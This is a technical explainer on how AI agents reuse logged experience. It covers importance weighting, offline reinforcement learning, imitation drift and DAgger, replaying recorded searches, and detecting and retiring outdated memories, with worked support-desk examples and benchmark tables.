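Whether a company keeps its agent's experience as notes or trains it into the weights, it starts from a log of what the agent did and what happened. The company wants to know how well the agent would do if it acted differently or met different customers, which the log doesn't directly show. Distribution shift is researchers' term for a difference between the conditions in which an agent gathered experience and those in which it uses it.

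### Why a log is not an experiment

Suppose the support agent has a quick fix, which copies one record, and a thorough fix, which rebuilds all the account's links to other services. Over a year it handles 1,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones. It uses the thorough fix mostly on the hard ones.

| | Quick fix | Thorough fix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard cases | 20 of 100 (20%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
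| All cases | 830 of 1,000 (83%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

The thorough fix works better than the quick fix on both easy and hard cases, but it looks far worse in the totals. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, happens because the agent used 90% of its quick fixes on easy cases and 90% of its thorough fixes on hard ones, so the totals mostly compare easy cases with hard cases.

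In an experiment, the company would have assigned a fix to each customer at random. Both fixes would then have been used on about the same mix of cases, and the thorough fix would have succeeded about 67.5% of the time and the quick fix about 55%. In the log, the old policy chose the fix based on factors that were related to the outcome.

The agent repaired 1,285 of the 2,000 accounts, or 64%. If a developer misread the totals and told it to use the quick fix every time, its success rate would fall to 55%. The bad rule would still seem to be working, because the quick fix's 55% in the new records would be higher than the thorough fix's 45.5% in the old ones.

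### Reweighting the log

A developer who knows how the old policy made its choices can correct for them. The standard method is importance weighting, which estimates the average reward of a new policy from records of an old one:

$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th case, $a_i$ is the action the agent took, and $r_i$ is 1 if the repair worked and 0 if it didn't. The fraction is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

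Take the new policy "always use the thorough fix". Every record of a quick fix gets a weight of 0. The old agent used the thorough fix on a tenth of easy cases, so each of those records gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and stands in for ten easy cases. On hard cases the weight is $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. The estimate is

$$\frac{95 \times 10 + 360 \times \frac{1}{0.9}}{2{,}000} = \frac{950 + 400}{2{,}000} = 67.5\%$$

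This matches what the coin toss would have found, and the company didn't have to run a new trial.

The method works only if, in each kind of case, the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. Statisticians call this condition overlap. Suppose the agent had used only the quick fix on easy cases and only the thorough fix on hard ones. With the same 40% success rate, the log would contain 400 successful thorough fixes, each with a weight of 1, and the formula would return 20%. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how often the thorough fix works on easy cases, but the developer couldn't tell this from the result.

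Rare actions satisfy this requirement but make the estimate unreliable. If the agent had tried the thorough fix on 1% of easy cases, the log would hold about ten such records, each with a weight of 100, and one lucky success would raise the estimate by five percentage points. Long tasks make this much worse, because the weight for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios at every step. If a new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 30 recorded steps, the attempt gets a weight of about 237, compared with about 0.001 if it is 0.8 times as likely. A few records can therefore dominate the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

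Unrecorded causes are harder to spot. Suppose the agent judged each case's difficulty from a phone call that isn't in the log. The developer can see only that the agent used each fix half the time, and so gives every thorough fix a weight of 2. The estimate is $455 \times 2 / 2{,}000 = 45.5\%$, the same wrong figure as before. Difficulty is a confounder, a cause that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. More records of the same kind would not correct the estimate, but they would make the developer more confident in it.

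A developer can avoid this problem by having the harness save the agent's probability of choosing each fix at the moment of choice. In this example, the weights would again be 10 and 1.11, and the estimate would be right even without the phone calls. Developers can rarely reconstruct these probabilities later, particularly when people made some of the decisions.

### When the customers or the systems change

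So far only the agent's policy has changed. The probability of any given record has three factors:

$$p(x, a, r) = p(x)\;\pi(a \mid x)\;p(r \mid x, a)$$

They are the mix of cases, the agent's choice of action, and how often that action works on that kind of case. A change in the mix needs a separate correction, which multiplies each record's weight by the new frequency of its kind of case divided by the old frequency. Suppose the company expects 80% of next year's cases to be hard. The correction then multiplies the weights of easy cases by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and those of hard cases by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. The estimate for "always thorough" falls to $(950 \times 0.4 + 400 \times 1.6)/2{,}000 = 51\%$.

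Reweighting old records cannot, on its own, correct for a change in how the system behaves. If engineers rebuild the login service, old successes describe a system that no longer exists. The same problem arises when a developer moves an agent's memories from a simulator to live use, or from one version of a program to the next. If a test copy of the company's systems updates addresses instantly but the real system takes an hour, "Ask the customer to try again straight away" is a correct lesson in the test copy but a bad one for real customers. Someone has to try at least some of the lessons in the new setting to find out which ones carry over.

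Fallah and colleagues prefer to train on live experience partly for this reason. Live records are realistic because they come from the real environment, whereas a realistic simulator of a complex environment can be too expensive to build.

Their experiment with an agent under attack also shows how much conditions can matter. Before any training, the defending model followed its rules 54.3% of the time, but only 27.2% of the time against the researchers' adaptive attacker. The defender's weights hadn't changed, so its earlier record was a poor guide to how it would do against a better attacker.

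### Guesses about actions nobody has tried

Importance weighting judges a policy that the developer already has in mind. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy using only a fixed log. Many methods do this by learning a value function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

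where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action the agent could take in $s'$, including actions that appear nowhere in the log. A neural network will produce an estimate for those too.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. Suppose the values estimated from the log for hard cases are 0.2 for the quick fix and 0.4 for the thorough fix. Nobody has ever handled a hard case by deleting the customer's account and creating a new one, but the network estimates the value of doing so at 0.7. The maximum is then 0.7, so the agent learns to delete accounts. It also overvalues any earlier action that leads to a hard case. This can happen even if the network's estimates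 aren't too high on average, because taking the maximum selects the ones that are. With only a fixed log, the agent can't try the deletion, see it fail and lower its estimate, as an agent that could act would.

The most obvious cause of error is missing data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two others. When outcomes are partly random, a small sample can misrepresent an action's likely results. Training also concentrates on situations that are common in the log, while the new policy may mostly encounter different ones. They add that reweighting the log doesn't solve the problem if the log lacks the actions that the new policy favours.

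The experiments used simulated robots, including a one-legged one that learns to hop. In one test, two agents with the same learning algorithm trained on the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

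To fix this, the researchers restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the log. A second network proposes such actions, and after small adjustments to them, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. In every test, this method matched or beat the policy that had gathered the data, even when that policy had acted at random 30% of the time. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that on Atari video games, too, existing methods did worse than the policy that had produced their data, and a version of the restricted method did better than all of those existing methods.

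For a simple version of the method, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the new policy does at least as well as the old one from any situation in the log. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, so one trial of an action is enough to learn what it does. That assumption fails at a support desk, where even the thorough fix works on some hard cases and fails on others that look the same.

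### Mistakes that compound over a long task

Copying an expert avoids guesses about untried actions, but the expert's records don't show how to recover from mistakes the expert never makes. For example, an expert who repairs logins never sends a password reset to an old address, so the records don't show what to do after sending one. An agent that makes this mistake is more likely to make another, because its training didn't cover the situation it is now in.

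Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert reaches, and the task has $T$ steps, each with a loss of at most 1. The imitator's expected loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, because the imitator has $T$ chances to make its first mistake and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 30 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 9 spoiled steps, whereas 30 unconnected decisions with the same error rate would produce 0.3 mistakes on average.

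This is a worst case, where the agent never recovers from one wrong action. Many mistakes are easy to undo. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the task's total cost when the expert takes over afterward, the bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. But here $\varepsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and expert records alone aren't enough to measure it.

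Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The imitator attempts the task, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. At the support desk, a senior technician would go through the agent's attempts, including the mistakes, and give the right next action at each point.

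Later theory gives better guarantees for plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. They proved that errors grow at most in proportion to the task's length if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the imitator uses one set of weights throughout. In general, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this. If the expert's choices are partly random, errors can still unavoidably grow with the square of the task's length unless mistakes are recoverable.

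These results mainly cover cases where some setting of the imitator's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. A small model imitating a much larger one may well have no such setting, and experiments with programming agents suggest that drift is a problem for them. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared two smaller models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose records they had learned from. The researchers computed an embedding of each attempt's history at every turn and measured how far the smaller models' embeddings were from the expert's. The gap narrowed until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing.

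They then collected a different kind of record, in which a student model starts the task and the expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns without being told of the switch. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the student on the expert's part. A student with 32 billion weights solved 36.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, after training on 3,000 ordinary expert records. When trained instead on 961 takeovers and 2,000 ordinary records, it solved 40.0%.

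Also training on the student's own part of these records lowered the score to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% from before the extra training. Training the larger student on its own complete attempts made it much worse, even though every attempt had succeeded. Its attempts were useful for showing the expert which situations to handle, but they were poor examples to copy.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the original procedure more closely. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher is chosen at random to act, and the student's share of turns grows as training goes on. Whichever acts, the student learns from the action the teacher would have taken. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of two students solved.

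| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the teacher's records | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the smaller student and the teacher in situations that the student had reached. With imitation, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The students that copied records were drifting as the theory predicts, although neither paper tested whether mistakes grow with the square of a task's length. Imitation alone still doubled or tripled the success rate, so expert records were very useful.

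### How language agents reuse their records

Agents that learn through notes usually skip these corrections. ReasoningBank, for instance, doesn't record how likely the agent was to choose each action or how often it tried the alternatives. If a model read all 2,000 of the support agent's repairs and wrote "the quick fix works 83% of the time and the thorough fix 45.5%", both numbers would be correct, but an agent that read the note and always chose the quick fix would do worse than before.

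A better note would include the conditions: "on hard cases, the thorough fix worked 360 times out of 900 and the quick fix 20 times out of 100". An agent can use this without any formula, because it compares the two fixes on similar cases. Some products aim to record when a method applies. Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, describes a Microsoft service that looks for successful patterns in an agent's past work and writes procedures stating when to use each one. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks. How sound such a procedure is depends on whether the log recorded the relevant differences between cases.

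A developer who trains the model's weights can partly correct for using data from an earlier version of the model. Fallah and colleagues' system reuses old interactions, so they multiply the training signal by an importance ratio, which is the current model's probability of giving a response divided by the probability when the model gave it. They clip the ratio to limit the influence of records from a very different policy. The ratio corrects for one response at a time, given the conversation so far, but not for the updated agent steering customers into different conversations.

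Even this requires access to the probabilities, and Li and colleagues note that developers can't get them from closed models such as Gemini and GPT. A company that uses such a model can still record each case's type and the alternatives the agent considered, and it can make a small share of harmless choices at random.

### Replaying a recorded search

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses a log for a narrower purpose. Its agents search for better solutions to technical problems, such as faster code. An agent makes an attempt, a program scores it, and the agent then either improves on that attempt or starts a new line of work. The scored attempts form a tree. A piece of code called the exploration policy determines which branches to continue, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop.

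Dream-RSI improves this code by replaying old searches. ("Dreaming" here means testing strategies, unlike Anthropic's feature of that name, which tidies notes.) A candidate policy starts with an empty tree. Each time it chooses a branch, the simulator reveals the next recorded attempt on that branch and the attempt's score. No model has to redo the attempt, so a replay takes almost no compute. After each real search, a model rewrites the policy three times, and the system tests the current version and the three new ones by replaying all the searches so far. Policies score higher for getting good results from few attempts and for running attempts in parallel. The highest-scoring version controls the next real search, which adds another tree to the collection.

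Suppose a recorded search has two branches. The attempts on branch A scored 3, 4 and 4, and those on branch B scored 2 and 6. A policy that opens both branches and then continues only the higher-scoring one reaches a best score of 4 after four attempts. A policy that opens both and continues each once reaches 6 in the same number of attempts. Replaying the record is enough to compare these policies, because both need only attempts that the search made. It cannot show what a third attempt on B or a first attempt on a new branch C would have scored.

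The missing answers affect what the system can learn. It measures a policy's result as a fraction of the best score in the recorded tree, so a policy can earn credit for reaching the old best sooner but not for finding something better. The replay also returns the same result every time, whereas a real agent might fail where it once succeeded. Order matters too, because in a real search the agent is told to read all earlier proposals before writing a new one. The 6 on branch B may therefore depend partly on what the agent learned from A, but a policy that skips A still gets the 6 in replay.

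Zheng and colleagues prove that the winning version of the policy never has a lower average replay score than the current one, because the current one is among the candidates. The proof does not cover real searches, so whether the new policy does better there has to be tested.

The test compared Dream-RSI with a second system that had the same models, starting policy and limits on each round, but never changed its policy. On two tasks that involved writing code for graphics processors, the second system needed 1.79 and 2.43 times as many attempts to produce similar results. On two other coding tasks, Dream-RSI's code ran 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast as the second system's after a similar number of attempts. On three mathematical problems, Dream-RSI did slightly better on one, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third.

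Both systems also wrote a program for the Lasso, a standard statistical calculation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dream-RSI made 317 attempts and the system with the fixed policy made 550. Dream-RSI's program took 2,931 milliseconds on average across six datasets, compared with 3,587 for the other program, but it was faster on only one of the six, a large dataset that dominated the average. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, Dream-RSI's program was faster on five of the six.

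Shivam repeats a more striking figure from the paper, that Dream-RSI made up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent. This compares its 317 attempts with 51,200 by SimpleTES, an earlier system that used a different and probably weaker model. The fixed-policy system, which used no replay, also beat SimpleTES's reported average with 93 times fewer attempts than SimpleTES. Compared with the fixed-policy system, replay reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 1.7.

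Replaying more history seems to help. On one of the graphics tasks, the final code scored 1.90 when the system replayed all earlier searches and 1.59 when it replayed only the latest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a policy fitted to a single search becomes too cautious, though the system also made more attempts with the full history (786 versus 430). On the same task, they tried the more usual way of reusing experience, where a model summarizes past attempts as written advice for the next round. The advice lowered the final score both with and without replay, possibly because it steered the agent away from ideas the earlier searches had never tried.

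## Do agents notice when a memory has gone out of date?

The support agent's March note was correct when the agent wrote it and became harmful in May, when engineers reversed the sync tool. The agent can't detect this from old records alone, so it has to notice the change from new evidence and then stop using the note.

Similarity search makes it harder for agents to notice that a memory is out of date, because a stale memory is still relevant and often matches a question better than its replacement does. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in LightMem, a memory system for chat assistants. When a question mentioned a user's old situation, the outdated memory came first in the search results 84% to 88% of the time, and the newer evidence came first 5% to 8% of the time. When the question mentioned neither the old situation nor the new one, the outdated memory came first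 only 25.5% of the time.

### Changes that nobody announces

If a user says "I've moved out of Seattle", the new message openly contradicts a stored address. People often leave such things unsaid. A user who once said they lived in Seattle may later mention setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it with two conditions. The new message $m_n$, together with common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, must imply that an old belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$ of the user is false:

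$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

And no message since the old one may have said so outright.

In the Seattle example, both messages concern the same attribute, the user's home. Conflicts are harder to notice when a change in one attribute invalidates a memory about another. A move to Portland also invalidates a stored commute in Seattle, even if the user never mentions the commute again. A user who cycles to work and then breaks a leg playing basketball won't be cycling for a while. A search for "cycling" wouldn't connect those two messages, so the system has to infer the consequence.

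Some implied changes are ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in their boot. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives there, but they could be on holiday. An assistant could sensibly ask whether the user had moved, so a perfect score on such cases may not be realistic.

### The STALE benchmark

STALE has 400 of these conflicts and asks three questions about each, for 1,200 in total. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the old and new messages in separate conversations and hid both among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For the cyclist, the three tests would look like this:

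- **Noticing.** "Does the user still commute by cycling?" The model should see that the old belief no longer holds.
- **Rejecting a false premise.** "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The model should object to the assumption.
- **Acting.** "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" The model should take the injury into account without a reminder.

Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last six rows are memory systems, which all ran on GPT-4o mini.

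| System | Overall | Notices (same attribute) | Notices (spreading change) | Rejects (same attribute) | Rejects (spreading change) | Acts (same attribute) | Acts (spreading change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
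| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.8 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
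| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| LiCoMemory | 7.6 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| A-mem | 5.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old situation still held, it flagged the problem only 30% of the time. Customers often phrase questions this way, so the direct test overstates how well the model would do in practice. The strongest models tested came out in February and March 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's large lead over the rest suggests that newer models could do much better.

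Most memory systems did no better than GPT-4o mini reading the conversations itself, although the researchers gave the plain model an advantage by removing some unrelated conversations to fit its context window. LightMem's searches returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even then, its answers were wrong 56% of the time on direct questions and 99% of the time on false premises. Earlier, when the new message arrived, LightMem had found the old memory among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

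Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to decide whether stored memories still hold when new evidence arrives. A model compares the evidence with old entries, including entries on other topics that the change might affect, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The answering model may rely only on active entries. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the improvement in noticing changes and rejecting false premises. CUPMem still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in acting on changes. It also depends on a fixed list of user attributes and costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

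### When the old method stops working

A support agent often learns of a change only because its usual fix fails. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) tests this situation in a simulation where an agent must choose the right tool for each task. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks. In the third, the tool that used to work stops working, and the task description doesn't reveal the change. The table shows average success in that phase over 50 runs.

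| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry | 0.210 |
| Keeps the latest successful entry | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after failures | 0.796 |
| Clears everything at the moment of the reversal | 0.812 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

An agent that remembers the old tool does worse than one with no memory, because it keeps choosing that tool, while the agent with no memory sometimes picks the right one by chance.

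Keeping only the latest entry made no difference in this test because the system saved only successes. After the reversal, the agent followed its old entry, failed and saved nothing, so the old entry remained the latest. The support agent would get stuck in the same way if it saved only repairs that worked. But replacing old values works well when new ones arrive as plain statements. On questions about facts that the text later updates, keeping the latest value scored 0.890, the same as TEPA, while keeping everything scored 0.583.

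TEPA learns from failures too. It files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts how often later evidence supports it ($s$) or conflicts with it ($f$). It then estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

TEPA retires an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule is slow to retire an entry with a long record of success. After 20 successes, retiring it would take 49 failures in a row. TEPA also retires an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, provided there are at least three outcomes. With both rules, it failed on average about two of the 40 tasks after the reversal. Retired entries go into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and TEPA can restore them if the old tool starts working again.

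Without retirement, TEPA's score fell to 0.211, so retiring entries was essential. Retirement can't explain the whole result, though, because clearing the memory at exactly the right moment scored only 0.812. TEPA may also have gained by keeping entries that were still valid or by learning the new tool sooner. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real data files and software tools, the scores were almost the same.

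In both versions, simple programs rather than language models chose the tools. A language model might ignore its notes after two failures, or it might blame the failures on something else and keep following the notes, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a real support agent would perform. TEPA also needs reliable keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of them, its score fell to 0.777. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040, compared with 0.080 for keeping everything. In a test of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out entries before using them did far better than keeping everything, but overall its results were statistically indistinguishable from having no memory.

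### Expiry and two kinds of date

The simplest precaution is to let memories expire, for example by deleting a note after 90 days, but it is hard to decide which date to count from. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system that ranks facts partly by when an agent last used them, so that useful facts aren't ranked low just for being old. But if an agent used a wrong note every day, the note would always count as fresh under this rule.

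*FadeMem* (2026) instead weakens an old memory when a newer one contradicts it, and weakens it more when the gap between them is longer. Suppose the weakening reaches its maximum at a gap of 30 days and the parameter that scales it is set to 1. A memory contradicted a month later then keeps $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ of its strength, but one contradicted the next day keeps $e^{-1/30} \approx 97\%$. Many next-day contradictions correct mistakes, and in those cases the old memory should keep none of its strength.

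Another option is to show the model each note's date and let it judge whether the note is still current. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt always gave the correct room as current information, and sometimes also included an outdated note. The 8-billion-weight model never followed a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look as current as possible, partly by giving it a newer date, the model followed it every time. A one-day difference was enough to produce most of the effect.

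Trusting the note with the newer date is reasonable if the date shows when the fact was true, but often it shows only when somebody wrote the note. If the support agent copies the March advice into a summary in June, that advice now appears under a June date.

Some memory stores therefore record two kinds of time. Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, define valid time as when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time as when the database recorded it. Each has a start and an end. Suppose the engineers reversed the sync tool on 12 May and the agent's store received the news on 20 May. The store ends the old fact's valid time on 12 May and records 20 May as the transaction time of the change. A developer can then see that on 15 May the tool was already copying in the new direction, but the agent's records still gave the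 old one. If the agent overwrote a customer's address that day, it acted on the best information it had, but if it did so on 25 May, it failed to use its own records. *post-graph-rag* (2026) similarly argues that transaction time lets a company explain a past decision by the evidence available then.

The two times also distinguish a change in the world from a mistake in the record. In *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026), the "retract" operation ends a fact's valid time, because the fact was true until then. The "correct" operation ends the transaction time of a faulty record and adds a replacement, because the record was wrong all along. If the agent had misread the tool's direction in March, "correct" would be the right operation, because the store should not keep listing that direction as true for March.

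Dating memories helps only if the search handles the dates well. On eight questions about time, Niksarli and Baheti found the answer five times by searching current memories and only three times by searching for what was valid on a given date. Their program fetched the 100 closest matches before checking the dates, so older versions crowded out the answer. Somebody also has to supply each memory's end date. When a user mentions a new flat, a memory store can easily mark the old address as out of date, but it gets no signal that the old commute is out of date too.

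### Tracing what depended on the old fact

PACMI addresses this by recording which memories rest on which others. The idea comes from the truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s, programs that stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when its reasons failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it to agents' notes. Suppose the store says that the sync tool copies the account record to the login service. This supports a second memory, that the tool fixes failed logins, and the agent has used that memory in a plan to run the tool on 40 accounts. When the May notice arrives, PACMI does the following:

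1. A language model compares the notice with up to six related memories and finds that it replaces the one about the tool's direction. PACMI marks that memory "superseded".
2. A program follows the links. It marks the memory about failed logins "needs verification" and the plan "historical only". Unconnected memories stay "active", however similar their wording.
3. The search adjusts each similarity score by the memory's status. For questions about the present, it adds 0.12 for active memories and 0.04 for those that need verification, and subtracts 0.10 for historical ones and 0.22 for superseded ones.
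4. Before the agent answers, a model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, the prompt states both the old fact and the current one.

The adjustment in step 3 can reverse a bad ranking. In the earlier search example, the March note scored 0.8 and the May notice 0.6. If PACMI had marked the March note superseded, the March note would have scored 0.58 and the May notice 0.72, ignoring some smaller bonuses.

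Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one with a false premise and one about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The CUPMem and A-MEM entries are for the researchers' own adaptations of those systems.

| Method | Present | False premise | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
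| Similarity and recency | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78 |
| Model rewrites old memories | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| CUPMem-style | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| A-MEM-style | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the next best system made 29, all of them on false premises. Most of PACMI's lead came from the check in step 4. Without it, accuracy on false premises fell to 50%. Without the tracing in step 2, total errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.057$). Each case had only six old memories and the search returned five entries, so the model nearly always saw the new evidence even without tracing. Tracing might matter more in a store with thousands of notes.

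Human annotators supplied the links, which is a larger limitation. Every case also used the same chain of three memories, where a change to the first always affected the other two, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI would wrongly retire memories that were still good. The premise check adds at most one model call per question.

In a follow-up with the same lead author, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe StateGraph, which tries to find the links automatically. It tests each possible link by asking a model whether the later belief would still hold if the earlier one were false. For example, a plan to meet at three on Friday depends on a free afternoon, so a Friday flight rules the meeting out. If a belief has other support, StateGraph keeps it. On the researchers' own 50 cases, StateGraph wrongly retired 5.2% of the memories it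 should have kept, compared with 19.0% without this test. On a combined measure of missed and mistaken retirements, it beat a reimplementation of CUPMem by 7 points for direct consequences and by 26 for chains of three or more steps.

These results are preliminary. The researchers ran no significance tests and had lost the record of how many runs they averaged. StateGraph's initial search proposed only 62.5% of the true links. On STALE, which has 400 cases and different authors, StateGraph scored 52.0% and the CUPMem reimplementation scored 51.7%, so the elaborate tracing made almost no difference there.

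### Why an invalid entry is worth keeping

In PACMI's test, the agent using the rewriting method answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. When one user changed profession from accountant to data scientist, the model replaced the old entry, so the agent could no longer say what the user had done before.

Keeping old entries also lets a company undo mistakes. If a model retires a good memory because it misread a message, somebody can restore it. Old entries can also show that facts conflicted. On 282 questions with conflicting facts, *StateFuse* (2026) found that a store of only the latest values gave the right answer 97.5% of the time, as often as stores that kept the conflict visible. But the latest-value store never revealed the conflict, so an agent using it would have had no reason to check before a risky action.

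A system can keep an old entry without showing it to the agent every time. When Hu and Ramachandran labelled each item with its source and date, their 8-billion-weight model was right 95% of the time and their 1.7-billion-weight model 72%. When they removed the outdated item from the prompt, both models were right every time. Ordinary searches should therefore skip invalid entries, which should be available only for questions about the past, audits and repairs. If a user asks to have personal information deleted, the company should erase it from the archive as well.

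## What happens when unchecked experience is reused and rewritten?

The March note became harmful because engineers changed a tool. A memory store can also get worse when nothing outside it changes, because agents make mistakes, save them and then work from what they saved. Suppose the support agent wrongly merges the accounts of two customers with the same name, sees no error message and records a success. The next agent that finds two matching names may read this record and copy the merge, adding a second precedent to the store.

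Mistakes can persist in at least three ways. An agent can copy a faulty record, a model can distort good records while rewriting them as lessons, and a deleted lesson can return from the records it influenced.

### Copying past mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied copying in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies network attacks from traffic data. Each agent starts with 100 to 180 records and retrieves one to four similar records as examples for each new task. In the main tests, all three ran on GPT-4o mini.

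The researchers varied the rule for saving new attempts. The strictest rule, which they call selective addition based on human evaluation, saves an attempt only if a person approves it. Checking thousands of attempts by hand was impractical, so they compared each attempt with the correct answer instead. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for saving | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
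|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save what a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Save what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that saved nothing new, although for network attacks the difference was only three tasks in 1,200. The health agent was three times as accurate when it saved only correct attempts (1,012 records at the end) as when it saved everything (2,411).

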